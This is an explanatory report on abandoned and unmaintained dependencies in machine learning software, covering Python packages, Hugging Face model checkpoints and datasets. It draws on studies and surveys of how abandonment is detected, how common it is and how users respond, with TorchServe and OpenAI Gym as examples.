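# Abandoned and Unmaintained Dependencies in the Machine Learning Software Supply Chain

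## What machine learning software depends on, and what counts as abandoned

A dependency is anything a program needs that somebody else publishes. Most modern software has many dependencies, and machine learning software has an unusual mix of code packages, trained model weights and datasets. The chain of suppliers behind a program is called its software supply chain. Companies, university groups and volunteers publish much of this material for free and owe their users nothing. When they lose interest, the files usually stay online and still install, so a user can rely on an abandoned dependency for years without noticing. This becomes a problem when someone finds a flaw and nobody is there to fix it, or when a stranger gets control of the name people use to download it.

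### From installation to first output

A developer who wants a small program that writes recipes would commonly start with transformers, a Python library from the company Hugging Face that loads and runs trained models. The developer uses an installer called pip to fetch it from PyPI, the main registry for Python. A registry is a public service from which installers fetch software by name.

The package page for Hugging Face's *transformers 5.9.0* (2026) lists nine required packages. These direct dependencies include numpy, for arithmetic on arrays, and tokenizers, for cutting text into the units a model reads. Each of the nine can require other packages, which can have requirements of their own. Packages installed this way are transitive dependencies, which the developer never asked for and may never learn are there. PyTorch, which does the actual computing, belongs to an optional group that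 the developer has to request.

Requirements seldom name one exact version. This release of transformers accepts any numpy from 1.17 onwards, but only versions of tokenizers from 0.22.0 to 0.23.0. Pip's resolver looks for a set of versions that fits all such ranges at once. According to pip's manual page *Dependency Resolution*, it starts with the newest version of the requested package, looks up what that version needs, picks the newest version of each of those packages, and repeats the process for their dependencies. When two choices clash, it goes back and tries an older version of one of them. Sometimes no combination works. If one package requires exactly version 2.3.1 of a third and another needs at least 2.4.2, the installation fails until somebody loosens a requirement. Mens and Decan (2024) note in *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges in Open Source Software Package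 Registries* that the problem is NP-complete for most package managers, so no known method solves every case quickly.

Because the resolver prefers new versions, the same instruction can install different software on different days. Hugging Face published 17 releases of transformers between 26 January and 20 May 2026. Hugging Face's *transformers-5.1.0 metadata and description*, for a February release, also lists nine required packages, including typer-slim, which typer had replaced by May.

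A lockfile stops this movement by recording the exact version of every direct and transitive package, so that later installations use the same versions. *PEP 751* (Cannon, 2024) proposed a common lockfile format for Python, which became a standard in March 2025. Before that, at least five tools each had their own way of locking versions. The format also stores a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. For code that comes straight from a source repository, it stores the identifier of a commit, which is one saved state of the repository. A lockfile will reinstall an abandoned package just as it would a maintained one.

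The next dependency is the checkpoint, the saved weights of a trained model together with the files needed to load it. The developer identifies it by a name of the form Author/ModelName, such as Qwen/Qwen2.5-1.5B, the first example in the library's instructions. The library downloads the files from the Hugging Face Hub, a public site that hosts models and datasets in repositories, and keeps a local copy.

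These repositories have a version history, as source code does. A user can request a particular revision, which Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation* defines as a branch, a tag or a commit hash. Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub* explains that without one, the user gets the latest version on the main branch. The Qwen example names no revision, so it fetches whatever the account's owner most recently put on the main branch, and no version range excludes any update.

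To tune the model on recipes, the developer also needs a dataset. Many datasets are stored on the same hub, and the same function downloads them by name. Others are only lists of web links with captions or labels, and each user downloads the pictures or pages from the original sites. These datasets depend on many site owners, who probably don't know the datasets exist.

The program then runs, and in Hugging Face's example, the prompt is about the secret to baking a really good cake and the first advice in the output is to use the right ingredients.

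### Model files that run code

Loading a checkpoint often only reads data, but it can also run a program. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) describe two ways this can happen in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting Ecosystems*, one of which involves pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. Some checkpoints use pickle files, which contain instructions for rebuilding an object, and these instructions can run arbitrary code while the file loads. The newer safetensors format, whose package is one of the nine that transformers requires, avoids this problem by storing only the numbers.

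Model repositories can also include code that is meant to run. A model with a new kind of internal layer cannot run on the code already in the library, so its developers put Python files next to the weights. If the user turns on trust_remote_code, the library downloads those files and runs them with full access to the user's system. Siddiq and colleagues found custom code in 36,697 of about 2.1 million model repositories on Hugging Face, or 1.74%. The share was 4.65% on the hub ModelScope and 100% on PyTorch Hub, which has only 26 repositories. The 1.74% is a share of repositories, not downloads, and it includes some very popular models, such as DeepSeek-R1, the paper's worked example. Custom files also need maintenance, because the library changes every few weeks and someone has to update the files when the functions they call change.

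### How many packages one library brings in

Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2025), in *Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks*, counted the direct and transitive dependencies of Python packages from the most popular machine learning projects on GitHub, and did the same for popular Linux projects. They found 305 for transformers and 14 for requests, a widely used Python package for fetching web pages. No package from the Linux projects had more than 150.

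The 305 figure for transformers is probably well above the number of packages that an ordinary user's installation brings in. Gao and colleagues give 14 as the total for requests "even at the development time", which suggests that they also counted tools that only a package's own developers install. The dependency list for transformers 5.1.0 supports this reading. It has nine required packages and puts everything else in optional groups, and the group for developers alone brings in a test framework, a Japanese dictionary and a client for OpenAI's services. The contrast with requests should still hold, since the quoted phrase implies the same kind of count for both.

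A long dependency list matters more in Python than in some other languages because any dependency, however deep in the tree, can read and change the variables of the program that loads it. Deep trees are also normal. Mens and Decan summarise the history of seven registries, not including PyPI, from 2012 to 2016. In those registries, most packages with dependencies had few direct ones and many transitive ones, and more than half of the packages at the top of a tree had at least three levels of dependencies below them. Checking only the nine names on the package page covers a small part of what will run.

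### Three tests of abandonment

In this report, a package, checkpoint or dataset is abandoned when nobody with the right to change or publish it responds any more. Outsiders have to infer this from public evidence. Researchers and registries have relied on an explicit notice from the owner, a long period without activity, and silence after somebody files an issue (a bug report or question) or offers a patch.

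An explicit notice is the clearest evidence that a project has been abandoned. Since 2017 GitHub has let owners archive a repository, which makes it read-only and puts a banner on it. In *Understanding the Response to Open-Source Dependency Abandonment in the npm Ecosystem*, a study of widely used JavaScript packages, Miller, Jahanshahi and colleagues accepted as evidence archived status, a "no maintenance intended" badge, or a phrase such as "no longer maintained" in the first ten lines of the README, a repository's introductory file. They checked the phrases by hand, because such wording can be misleading. When Coelho and Valente (2017) searched the README files of popular GitHub projects for similar wording in *Why Modern Open Source Projects Fail*, they got 207 hits, but only 76 of those projects had stopped. In one of the others, "deprecated" referred to a few functions, not the whole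 project.

Registries have made it awkward for owners to give such notices. For years, the owner of a PyPI project had to upload a new release to label it inactive. In August 2025, PyPI (2025) began publishing an "archived" status for whole projects in a form that installers can read. However, the default status is "active", so a project stays marked as active if its owner leaves without changing it.

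Many owners leave without saying so. *Understanding Abandonment and Slowdown Dynamics in the Maven Ecosystem* (2025) makes the general point that maintainers cannot always be relied on to announce their departure. In *MALTA*, Panter and Nasir U. (2026) examined packages that seem fine by version lag (how far an installed version is behind the latest release) but that the paper's own scores mark as abandoned. On average, these had gone 2,019 days (more than five years) without a commit, yet the owners had archived only 9.8% of the repositories. Andrew Nesbitt surveyed the most heavily used packages across sixteen package managers and found a much higher share, with 322 of 713 dead repositories archived. However, Nesbitt counts every archived repository as dead, which raises the share.

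Inactivity is easier to measure, since anyone can look up the date of the last commit. Coelho and Valente asked developers of popular projects that had gone a year without a commit whether the project was still maintained. Of the 118 who replied, 101 said it was not and 17 said it was, including one who was writing a new version outside the main branch. This 14% error rate probably overstates how often a year of inactivity wrongly marks a project as unmaintained, because fewer than a third of the developers replied, and those who have abandoned their projects are the least likely to reply.

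Miller and colleagues used a stricter definition to reduce false alarms. A package counted as abandoned only if it had at least two years with ten or more contributor actions a year, followed by two years with none. They had tried looser versions, but allowing even three commits a year in the quiet period let in too many packages that were complete and still received occasional fixes. Almost all the packages the strict rule identified were abandoned, but it missed projects that fade slowly.

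An abandoned repository can also look active. Nesbitt's *Dumb Ways for an Open Source Project to Die* describes repositories in which every recent commit comes from a bot that updates version numbers. A rule based on the last commit date classifies them as healthy, although no human has looked at them for years.

The remaining test is whether anyone answers. Nesbitt built the survey of heavily used packages around it and sorted repositories into four groups:

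- **Active:** people, not bots, commit regularly, or there was a release in the past year.
- **Dormant:** there is little or no development, but someone with write access closed an issue, merged a patch or made a commit in the past year.
- **Dead:** the owner has archived the repository, or people filed issues or patches in the past year and nobody with write access did anything in response.
- **Unknown:** there was no activity, and nobody filed anything either.

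This test comes closest to the definition of abandonment, but it has weak points. *What About Our Bug?*, a study of 30,340 bug reports in 500 of the most depended-upon npm packages, found that the median project responded to 70% of its reports. One ignored report therefore proves little, since even a well-kept project may leave three in ten unanswered. A maintainer can also merge spelling corrections for years without ever working on a hard bug. If the only account that can publish to the registry belongs to someone who has left, users never receive the fixes accepted into the source code. The test also works only if somebody has made a request, and almost a fifth of the repositories in the survey fell into the unknown group.

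PyPI's own rule combines two of the tests. Under *PEP 541* (Langa, 2017), a project is abandoned only if it has had no release for twelve months, its owner shows no activity on the project's home page, and the owner cannot be reached. PyPI's staff try to contact the owner at least three times, through every e-mail address they can find, and give up after six weeks. This slowness is justified because they can transfer an abandoned project's name to a new owner, and a mistake would take the project away from someone who was merely busy. A user deciding whether to build on a package cannot cause that harm, so they can act on much weaker signs of abandonment.

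### Finished packages and untouched checkpoints

The inactivity test is least reliable for software that is complete. Some of the most widely used packages are about forty lines long. They do one thing, the language features they rely on hardly change, and there is nothing to add. In the survey by Coelho and Valente, 17 developers said their project had stopped because it was finished. One wrote that "this thing works great and needs no updates for any reason". Small packages are common in Python too. Mens and Decan cite a study that classed 10.5% of the packages on PyPI as trivial, meaning very small or with very little in them.

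A finished package and an abandoned one can have the same commit history, with a burst of commits in 2017 and nothing since. If someone reports a security flaw or a new Python version breaks the code, the finished package's owner publishes a fix within days or weeks, but the abandoned package has no one to fix it. Before such an event, no one can tell the two apart from the commit log, and Miller and colleagues did not try. They dropped 7,124 packages, about a fifth of those they started with, because contributors had never been active enough for later inactivity to suggest abandonment.

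Most checkpoints are probably in the same position as those 7,124 packages. An active package owner usually publishes releases or fixes. Someone who uploads a checkpoint is normally done with it, because further training produces a different model, usually with a new name. Alibaba released Qwen3 in April 2025, but more than a year later the instructions for transformers still began with a Qwen2.5 checkpoint. A repository with no commits since its first week is to be expected whether its author is attentive or is a student who graduated and lost access to the account.

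Users can still check for abandonment by contacting the author, at least in principle, because the hub has discussion pages and accepts proposed changes, and an active author can reply. A lack of response is also stronger evidence of abandonment in the minority of repositories that contain custom code, because that code needs repairs as the library around it changes. If users report that a model no longer loads and no one responds, that is the same kind of evidence as an ignored bug report against a package.

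## How many packages are abandoned and who still uses them

Published estimates of the share of abandoned packages range from about 4% to 61%. They differ mostly because researchers counted different packages and tested for abandonment in different ways. Large registries hold hundreds of thousands of packages that hardly anyone has installed and whose developers had little reason to keep working on them. The share is much lower among widely used packages, but a program with a hundred dependencies will still probably include a few abandoned ones.

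### Heavily used packages in sixteen package managers

The May 2026 survey that classified repositories as active, dormant, dead or unknown covers only heavily used packages. Its author took the top packages from each registry, ranked by a mix of downloads and the number of repositories that depend on them. This produced a sample of 8,606 packages from 5,874 repositories. For each repository, the author collected a year of commits, issues and proposed patches, checked who had closed or merged anything, and looked up the last release and which accounts could publish.

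Of the 5,874 repositories, 48.8% were active, 20.2% dormant, 12.1% dead and 18.9% unknown. Inactivity alone was not enough to classify a repository as dead, because the author wanted to avoid listing projects whose owners had only taken a year off. The rule doesn't entirely prevent that mistake, since a repository still counts as dead if a single issue arrives during its owner's year away.

Each group can include repositories whose condition doesn't match its label. Some active repositories publish several packages, and one can be neglected while the others are maintained. A repository can qualify as dormant with only one closed issue in a year, and closing an issue is much easier than fixing a security flaw. In 156 of the dormant repositories, only one person with write access had done anything all year. The dead group includes archived projects that were complete or whose owners had moved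 development elsewhere. The unknown group includes both finished and abandoned packages.

If every unknown repository were dead, the overall dead share would be 31.0% instead of 12.1%. The uncertainty is much smaller for Python. Of the 458 PyPI repositories in the survey, 335 were active, 73 dormant, 37 dead and 13 unknown. The dead share was 8.1%, and it would rise only to 10.9% if all 13 unknown repositories were dead.

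The same calculation for npm gives a range of 11.3% to 39.8%, because the status of 455 of its 1,599 repositories is unknown. The most-used npm packages include hundreds of tiny utilities that nobody files issues for. Popular Python packages are probably larger on average, so users regularly report problems and there is a record of whether anyone responds.

| Package manager | Repositories | Active | Dormant | Dead | Unknown | Dead share | Share if all unknown are dead |
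|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI (Python) | 458 | 335 | 73 | 37 | 13 | 8.1% | 10.9% |
| conda (scientific software) | 302 | 202 | 53 | 12 | 35 | 4.0% | 15.6% |
| npm (JavaScript) | 1,599 | 578 | 385 | 181 | 455 | 11.3% | 39.8% |
| Cargo (Rust) | 580 | 365 | 95 | 69 | 51 | 11.9% | 20.7% |
| Go | 530 | 188 | 122 | 107 | 113 | 20.2% | 41.5% |
| Julia | 173 | 34 | 34 | 37 | 68 | 21.4% | 60.7% |

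A repository that publishes to more than one of these registries is counted in the row for each. PyPI and conda, the two that matter most for machine learning, have some of the lowest shares of dead repositories in the survey. Go's high figure may be partly an artefact. According to the survey, some of those projects may have moved to a new address while Go's download service kept the old one working, so users had no reason to notice.

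Packages from the 713 dead repositories have about 290 million dependents in total. A project that uses ten of these packages is counted ten times. The packages with the most dependents are mostly small npm utilities, with three to five million each. A flaw is less likely in a utility of forty lines, but people also have little reason to read the code again.

Owners had left 391 of the 713 unarchived and open to requests, and 321 of those received at least one issue from a human during the year. In 243, someone submitted at least one patch, but none were merged. Even a merged patch might not have reached users, since 1,414 dead or dormant packages have only one account that can publish a release. Across the survey, 110 published security advisories list no fixed version.

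### What users do when an npm package stops

Miller and colleagues studied how quickly npm packages became abandoned between January 2015 and December 2020, and how their users reacted. A survey of a single moment can't show either. They began with 1,063,835 packages and kept the 36,164 that had at least 10,000 downloads in some month. They dropped 940 that shared a repository with other packages, because they could not tell which package the activity belonged to. They also dropped packages with too little activity to judge, which left 28,100.

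Of these, 4,108, or 15%, became abandoned within the six years. The 15% includes packages that stopped at any time during that period, while the survey's 12.1% covers only repositories that were dead on one date. The 15% is an undercount because the test for silent abandonment needs two years of records on either side of the break, so it could only find packages that stopped in the middle two years. Explicit notices counted in all six years.

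The abandoned packages had about as many peak downloads and GitHub stars as those that survived, so a developer who chose only popular packages would still have run into abandonment.

Miller and colleagues searched for affected projects in World of Code, a research archive that indexes nearly all public open-source code. They found 2,046,047 projects that had depended on one of the abandoned packages at some time. They drew a random sample of 60,000 and reconstructed each project's dependencies at the date of abandonment. In the sample, 8,305 directly depended on the package at that date, and 2,288 of those had at least one later commit. Extrapolating to all 2,046,047 projects gives an estimated 283,207 exposed projects, of which an estimated 78,023 were still active.

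That is an average of 19 active projects for each abandoned package. GitHub's pages often show thousands or hundreds of thousands of dependents for the same packages. Many of those projects had become inactive before the package was abandoned, and many others adopted it afterward. GitHub also lists projects that depend on the package only through another package. The 290 million links in the May 2026 survey probably include many such cases, so they are a poor measure of how many people would have to act if a package failed.

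The average of 19 leaves out some important users. The archive contains only public code, so companies' private programs are missing, and Miller and colleagues did not count transitive dependents. A transitive user can do little except wait for the package in between to drop the abandoned one, so the few direct dependents have a lot of influence. Miller and colleagues point out that a departing maintainer could feasibly contact these direct dependents if a tool existed to find them. About half of the exposed active projects had no stars on GitHub, and many were hobby projects or personal websites. About 8% had a hundred or more stars.

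By September 2023, 419 of the 2,288 exposed projects (18%) had removed the abandoned package, taking 13.5 months on average. For comparison, the same researchers found that 17% of projects installed an ordinary update to a dependency and 44% installed a security fix. Some of the projects that never removed the abandoned package had stopped development themselves, so the removal rate among projects that stay active for years should be higher than 18%.

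The comparison with updates makes the response to abandonment look better than it is. Miller and colleagues excluded every case in which a project's version range let the new release in automatically. These cases made up 33% of the ordinary updates and 70% of the security fixes. Abandonment has no automatic equivalent, so someone has to find a replacement, switch to a copy that others maintain, or remove the function.

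Projects were more likely to remove an abandoned dependency if they kept their other dependencies up to date or had the usual signs of good organisation, such as contribution guidelines and a code of conduct. Tools such as Dependabot, which alert developers to new versions and known vulnerabilities, made no significant difference. This is unsurprising, because an abandoned package has no new versions to report.

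Projects were quicker to remove an abandoned package when its owners had announced the end of maintenance. Miller and colleagues compared packages that had an explicit notice with packages whose maintenance had stopped without one, controlling for the size, age and habits of the projects using them. At any given moment, a project that still had the package was 1.58 times as likely to remove it if there was a notice (95% confidence interval 1.26 to 1.98). This is a ratio of rates, so it does not mean that 58% more projects eventually remove the package. For example, if 1% of the remaining users dropped a package without a notice each month, 1.58% would drop one with a notice, and after two years 21% and 32% of users would have left, respectively.

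The notice may not explain the whole difference, because owners chose whether to leave one, and those who did may also have told users what to use instead. The two groups also start from different dates. For a package without a notice, we count from the last commit, when no user could have known that it was the last. For a package with one, we count from when the notice appears. Part of the 1.58 is therefore the time users take to suspect that a package is abandoned, which a notice would save them.

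### Python packages that stop without a notice

Deprecation notices are rare on PyPI. *An Empirical Study on Package-Level Deprecation in Python Ecosystem* (Zhong, He and colleagues, 2024) examined all 415,151 packages on the registry in January 2023. The study classified a package as inactive only if it had gone a year without a commit and was overdue for a release based on its own release history.

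The second test predicts the next release from the gaps between earlier ones, giving recent gaps more weight. The latest gap counts for 60%, the one before it for 24%, the next for 9.6%, and so on. If a package's last three gaps were 300, 200 and 100 days, from oldest to newest, the formula predicts the next release after 60 + 48 + 28.8 = 136.8 days. A package that has always had a release every few years does not count as inactive under this test after a year without one.

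By these tests, 103,733 packages were inactive, a quarter of the registry. Zhong and colleagues searched READMEs, later issues and installation programs for wording such as "unmaintained" and found notices for only 1,596 of these packages. Another search found 8,932 packages with archived repositories, and the two groups together contain 9,173 distinct packages. The paper reports that 1% of inactive packages had a notice, but its own counts imply a share between 1.5% and 8.8%, depending on how many of the archived packages were also inactive, so more than 90% of inactive packages had no notice.

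Some of the silent packages were finished, but most were probably abandoned. Zhong and colleagues wrote to the developers of 2,000 of them and got 118 valid replies. More than half said their package was deprecated, meaning it would get no more maintenance. Three-quarters did not intend to announce this. They most often mentioned a lack of time, and 38% did not know how to announce it. PyPI had no status for archived projects at the time. Its new one should help owners who don't know how to announce a deprecation, but not those who no longer think about their package.

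A second questionnaire went to developers whose packages depended on one that had carried a notice for at least six months. Of the 106 who replied, two-thirds had not known about the notice. More than two-thirds said they rarely or never checked whether their dependencies were still maintained, although nearly 90% wanted to be told if one was not. The response rate was about 5%, so these shares are rough. People who care about the subject were probably more likely to answer, which would make true awareness even lower.

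These replies help explain why so few projects in the npm study reacted. Almost all the Python notices were on the project's home page, usually as GitHub's archive banner or a line in the README. A developer whose installer fetches the package automatically has no reason to visit that page. Only 8.7% of the notices named an alternative, although 39% of the surveyed developers who had stopped work knew of one.

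Even so, notices were associated with somewhat better outcomes for users. Zhong and colleagues found that packages with a notice gained an average of 1.15 fewer new dependents than similar inactive packages without one, and had about 17% fewer unanswered issues. Like the npm result, this finding is observational, so it can't separate the effect of a notice from the effect of the kind of owner who leaves one.

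*Security Issues in Language-based Software Ecosystems* (Vaidya, De Carli and colleagues, 2019) gives an older count, which treated every package without a release in the past twelve months as abandoned. By that rule, about 496,000 of 801,000 npm packages (61%) and 74,000 of 130,000 PyPI packages (57%) were abandoned.

The rule was much looser than the later ones. It was based only on releases, so a project with daily commits but no release for thirteen months counted as abandoned. It required no earlier period of activity, so it included packages uploaded once as an experiment. It also covered the whole registry, while Miller and colleagues first excluded the 97% of npm packages that had never reached 10,000 downloads in a month. Vaidya and colleagues warned that their method probably overestimated abandonment because it also counted finished packages. The drop from 57% of PyPI in 2019 to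 8.1% in 2026 therefore does not show that maintenance improved.

### Packages built on TensorFlow and PyTorch

Nobody appears to have published a count of abandoned machine learning packages. The 8.1% figure for PyPI covers heavily used Python packages of every kind, and the survey has no separate figure for machine learning.

The closest study concerns packages that stopped depending on the two main deep learning frameworks, TensorFlow and PyTorch. *Characterizing Deep Learning Package Supply Chains in PyPI* (Gao, He and colleagues, 2023) used a copy of PyPI's records from November 2021 to find every package with a version that required either framework, directly or through other packages. The resulting supply chains contained 2,567 packages for TensorFlow and 3,278 for PyTorch.

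A package counted as having left a chain if its newest release no longer required the framework or anything built on it. 364 packages (14%) had left the TensorFlow chain and 201 (6%) had left the PyTorch chain, and the number leaving per quarter was rising. The researchers found a stated reason for 83 of the packages that left TensorFlow's chain and 44 of those that left PyTorch's. The most common reason for leaving the TensorFlow chain was incompatibility. TensorFlow came as three separate packages for different hardware, and installing one could overwrite another. Developers who left the PyTorch chain mostly wanted simpler packages or smaller downloads, since either framework takes up hundreds of megabytes.

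These departures do not indicate abandonment, because a package leaves the chain only when its owner publishes a new version without the dependency. Some of the departed packages kept the framework as an optional extra. An abandoned package stays in the chain indefinitely because nobody edits its requirements. Any abandoned packages with no later release are therefore among the roughly 2,200 and 3,100 that remained, and the study did not look for them.

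Its map of the chains shows where abandonment would do the most damage. Only 276 packages (11%) in the TensorFlow chain and 429 (13%) in the PyTorch chain had any other package depending on them. If one of the others loses its maintainer, this affects the people who install it directly but no other package in the chain. A few packages have many dependents. In the PyTorch chain, 943 packages depended on torchvision, which supplies standard datasets and models for work with images. PyTorch's developers publish torchvision, so it is less exposed to one volunteer losing interest, but companies and large projects also stop maintaining software.

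### Three machine learning projects that ended

TorchServe, an example from PyTorch itself, lets other programs send inputs to a trained model through a web address and get predictions back. A notice in its documentation is headed "Limited Maintenance", but states that the project is no longer actively maintained and that no updates, bug fixes or security patches are planned. TorchServe's repository carries the same warning and had been archived by 11 August 2025, according to ecosyste.ms, an open index of software packages.

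People kept installing *torchserve*. In April 2025, its ecosyste.ms page showed 96,882 downloads in the previous month and 119 repositories that depended on the package. In December 2025, months after the package was archived, its page on Cloudsmith, a company that sells package hosting, showed 28,825 downloads a week, or roughly 124,000 a month. The two indexes may count differently, so this is weak evidence of growth, but there is no sign of users leaving in large numbers. Download totals also include automated systems that rebuild the same program every day, so they can't be converted into a number of people.

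This matters more for TorchServe than for a small utility because a model server accepts requests over a network. TorchServe's users have been told explicitly that its developers may never fix new vulnerabilities.

OpenAI's Gym is a Python library for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. It gave researchers a common way to connect learning programs to test environments such as games. The Farama Foundation, which now maintains Gym's successor, reports that maintenance gradually declined until Gym was wholly unmaintained in late 2020. OpenAI gave control of the repository to outside developers in early 2021 and work resumed, so a rule that counts a package as abandoned only after two years without activity would have missed the gap.

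The new maintainers later moved their work to a separate package called Gymnasium. According to Gym's documentation, Gym will get no further updates or bug fixes, and users of its last version can switch to the first matching version of Gymnasium by changing one line of code. The *gymnasium 1.3.0* page in CERN's copy of the Python registry shows that Gymnasium still had new releases in 2026.

Despite the notice and the easy replacement, Gym remains in wide use. Its latest release on PyPI is still 0.26.2. The *Package Usage* page for Gym on code.gouv.fr, the French government's software index, lists 389 packages that depend on it and 723,477 downloads in a month. The download count dates from February 2026 or earlier, but by then the last release was already more than three years old. Some of this use is harmless, for example when a researcher needs the original version to rerun an old experiment.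 The 389 packages are a bigger problem, because anyone who installs one that still requires Gym also gets Gym, even if they wouldn't have chosen it.

The label "abandoned" only partly fits Gym. Nobody is going to fix the old package, so for anyone who keeps using it, it might as well be abandoned. But its last maintainers left instructions and continued the work under another name, so moving off Gym is much easier than moving off TorchServe, whose notice names no successor.

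A related project, OpenAI's *Gym Retro*, turns classic video games into Gym environments. Its owner archived the repository on 29 May 2026, and a GitHub banner now marks it as read-only. But the README still lists the project's status as "Maintenance (expect bug fixes and minor updates)", and the newest supported version of Python is 3.8. A search of README files for words such as "unmaintained" would miss this project, and a user who reads a copy of the README elsewhere would expect fixes that the archived repository can no longer accept.

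## Orphaned model checkpoints on public hubs

A checkpoint is orphaned when its author has left, deleted the account or stopped maintaining it while other people still use it. Its weights don't change, so it can keep giving the same output for years. Users run into trouble when the software around it changes, when they need to ask how it was trained, or when its page disappears. What they see depends on how the author left.

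| What the author does | What a user sees | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| Stops responding | The same page as before, perhaps with unanswered questions | Everything, until the software around the checkpoint changes |
| Deletes the repository or makes it private | A "404" error, meaning that there is no such public page | Copies that people have already downloaded |
| Deletes the account | The same error for everything the account held | Copies that people have already downloaded |
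| Renames the repository or the account | The new page, because the hub forwards the old address | The old name, for as long as the forwarding lasts |
| Moves the checkpoint to another site | A 404, unless the author leaves the old page up | Existing copies, and the new site for those who find it |

Renaming is the mildest case, since the author is usually still around. Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues collected records of 760,460 models and 175,000 datasets from Hugging Face in July 2024 for *The ML Supply Chain in the Era of Software 2.0* (2024), and found 596 renamed models. The hub forwards requests for the old name to the new one, for example from xlm-roberta-base to FacebookAI/xlm-roberta-base. The researchers could not determine how long this forwarding lasts or what happens if someone else takes the old name.

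### Authors who go quiet

When an author stops responding, the hub keeps serving the files and the page looks the same, so the commit history is the obvious place to look for signs of neglect. In *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face*, Castaño, Franch and colleagues (2023) examined the histories of more than 380,000 models, using data from November 2023. Of these models, 71% had fewer than five commits. The median model had three commits and one author, and the median time between commits was 27 minutes. This suggests that people typically upload the weights, correct the description or a settings file within the hour, and then leave the repository alone.

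A long commit history can also make a model look better maintained than it is. Some training programs upload weights automatically as they run, which Castaño and colleagues say gives "an illusion of high maintenance". A program that uploads a checkpoint every 1,000 steps of a 50,000-step run makes 50 commits without anyone maintaining the model. One repository had 97,237 commits. Two of the most frequent contributors on the hub were bots, SFconvertbot and librarian-bot.

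The researchers also sorted the models into two groups with a clustering algorithm, which groups items with similar measurements. It used six measurements per model: the number of commits, commits per month, the average and longest gaps between commits, the number of contributors, and the share of closed discussions. The algorithm put 62,818 models (16%) in a high-maintenance group and 319,477 (84%) in a low-maintenance one. Models averaged 28.7 commits in the first group and 3.0 in the second.

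The 84% figure is not a rate of abandonment. The researchers told the algorithm to make two groups, so it would have found a less active group on any hub. A checkpoint that was complete when uploaded belongs in that group even if its author answers every question. An abandoned model that had a busy first month could also land in the more active group, because the six measurements do not include the date of the last commit.

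The share of closed discussions is the closest measure of whether anyone responds. It averaged 17.3% in the high group and 0.1% in the low group, but the low figure probably reflects a lack of discussions more than a lack of replies. Models in the low group averaged 0.25 likes, so few people were there to ask anything. Models in the high group averaged 11,390 downloads, against 241 in the low group, so upkeep is concentrated on the models that people use, as it is with packages.

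The hub is now about seven times as large, but there doesn't seem to be a newer count of inactive models. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found 2,669,500 public model repositories on 28 February 2026. Excluding those less than about six months old or under 300 MiB left 967,002, of which only 66,909 (7%) had two or more likes. Likes are a crude measure of use, but most of these checkpoints probably have too few users for anyone to notice if the author left.

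### Popular models that fail to run

Another way to look for neglect is to download models and try them. Li, Petrovic and Park did this for *Bolo* (2026), a project to collect models that are known to work. They started with the models on Hugging Face that the transformers library supports and kept those with more than 48,754 downloads, the average when models with no downloads are excluded. They then dropped models larger than 16 GB and those that require the user to accept an outside agreement. This left 5,444 models for 22 kinds of task, such as classifying images or labelling words in a sentence.

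For each task, the researchers copied the example code and the list of required packages from Hugging Face's official documentation. They ran every model with that code on version 5.3.0 of transformers. On average across the tasks, 69.3% of models ran. The researchers then used the error messages for each task to identify and install missing packages, which raised the average to 88%. Most of the remaining models ran after AI agents repaired the code.

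These figures average the tasks' percentages, giving each task equal weight. If 60% of a thousand models ran for one task and 80% of ten models ran for another, the average would be 70%, although only about 60% of all the models ran. The sample leaves out 2,934 popular models that the standard code doesn't cover, some of which may work with their authors' instructions.

A failure in this test is weak evidence that an owner has stopped maintaining the model. Installing missing packages fixed more than half of the initial failures, without any action by the models' owners. The test used one generic piece of code for each task, but a model's own page may give different code that works. A checkpoint from 2021 can also fail in 2026 because of a library change its owner never heard about. Li and colleagues did not contact the owners, so they could not distinguish those who would fix the problem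 within a day from those who left years ago.

A successful run is also weak evidence that a model's owner is still active, because a weights file in a common format can load for years after its author has closed the account, provided that someone kept a copy. But if nearly a third of popular models fail on the first attempt, as in these runs, many users will at some point want help from the author.

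### Checkpoints that disappear

Deleted checkpoints are easier to count than neglected ones, because anyone can check whether a page loads. For *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023), researchers tried to copy the 63,182 model repositories on Hugging Face over two days in August 2022. Only 186 copies (0.3%) failed, and the researchers believed this was because names had changed during the copying, so the figure is a poor measure of deletion.

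*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, by Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), identifies 33,870 models that other models were built on and reports that 1,612 of them (4.8%) were missing because of deletion. This count covers the hub's whole history, since a model deleted years ago still appears in it if at least one surviving page names it as a source. Every missing model had at least one other model built on it, so each deletion could affect people beyond the model's own users.

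Some of the 1,612 may never have been deleted. Stalnaker and colleagues had the same problem in 2024, when they could not match 2,501 base-model declarations, which named up to 1,371 different models, to anything on the hub. They listed removal as one possible cause, along with models being made private, untraceable renaming, models from outside the hub and typos.

None of these counts separates deleted repositories from deleted accounts, because both produce the same error. Users also cannot tell whether a repository was deleted or made private. When several of Stability AI's Stable Diffusion 2 checkpoints began returning 404s, people on Hugging Face's forum, including one in the middle of a project that needed the model, could only guess why.

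Companies that sell access to models on their own servers tend to withdraw them faster than public hubs do, but explain the removals better. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) found that ten of the fifteen models from one provider that it had named in work finished by 11 June were gone by 17 August 2026. The provider's servers returned error 410, which means permanently removed, and gave the retirement date. Users lose access to a hosted model on that date, whereas anyone who has downloaded a checkpoint can keep using it.

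*From Release to Adoption* (2025) sorted the problems that open-source projects reported with trained models and found 37 cases of missing model or checkpoint files. In some cases the user may not have downloaded the file, so the number shows only that the problem occurs.

### Models built on other people's models

Deleting one checkpoint can affect many others, because most people modify a base model instead of training one from scratch. They may fine-tune it (train it further on examples of a particular task), quantize it (store its numbers less precisely so that it fits on a smaller computer), or merge it with another model. Someone else can then do the same to the result, which produces a chain of models with different owners.

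Stalnaker and colleagues used the base models that owners had declared to reconstruct 53,151 chains of derived models. The median chain had four models, a quarter had nine or more, and the longest had 40. In 43,507 of the chains (82%), the owner of the last model owned no other model in the chain. A typical user at the end of a chain therefore relies on several strangers. Many of those strangers have little presence on the hub, where 61.5% of model owners had only one public model.

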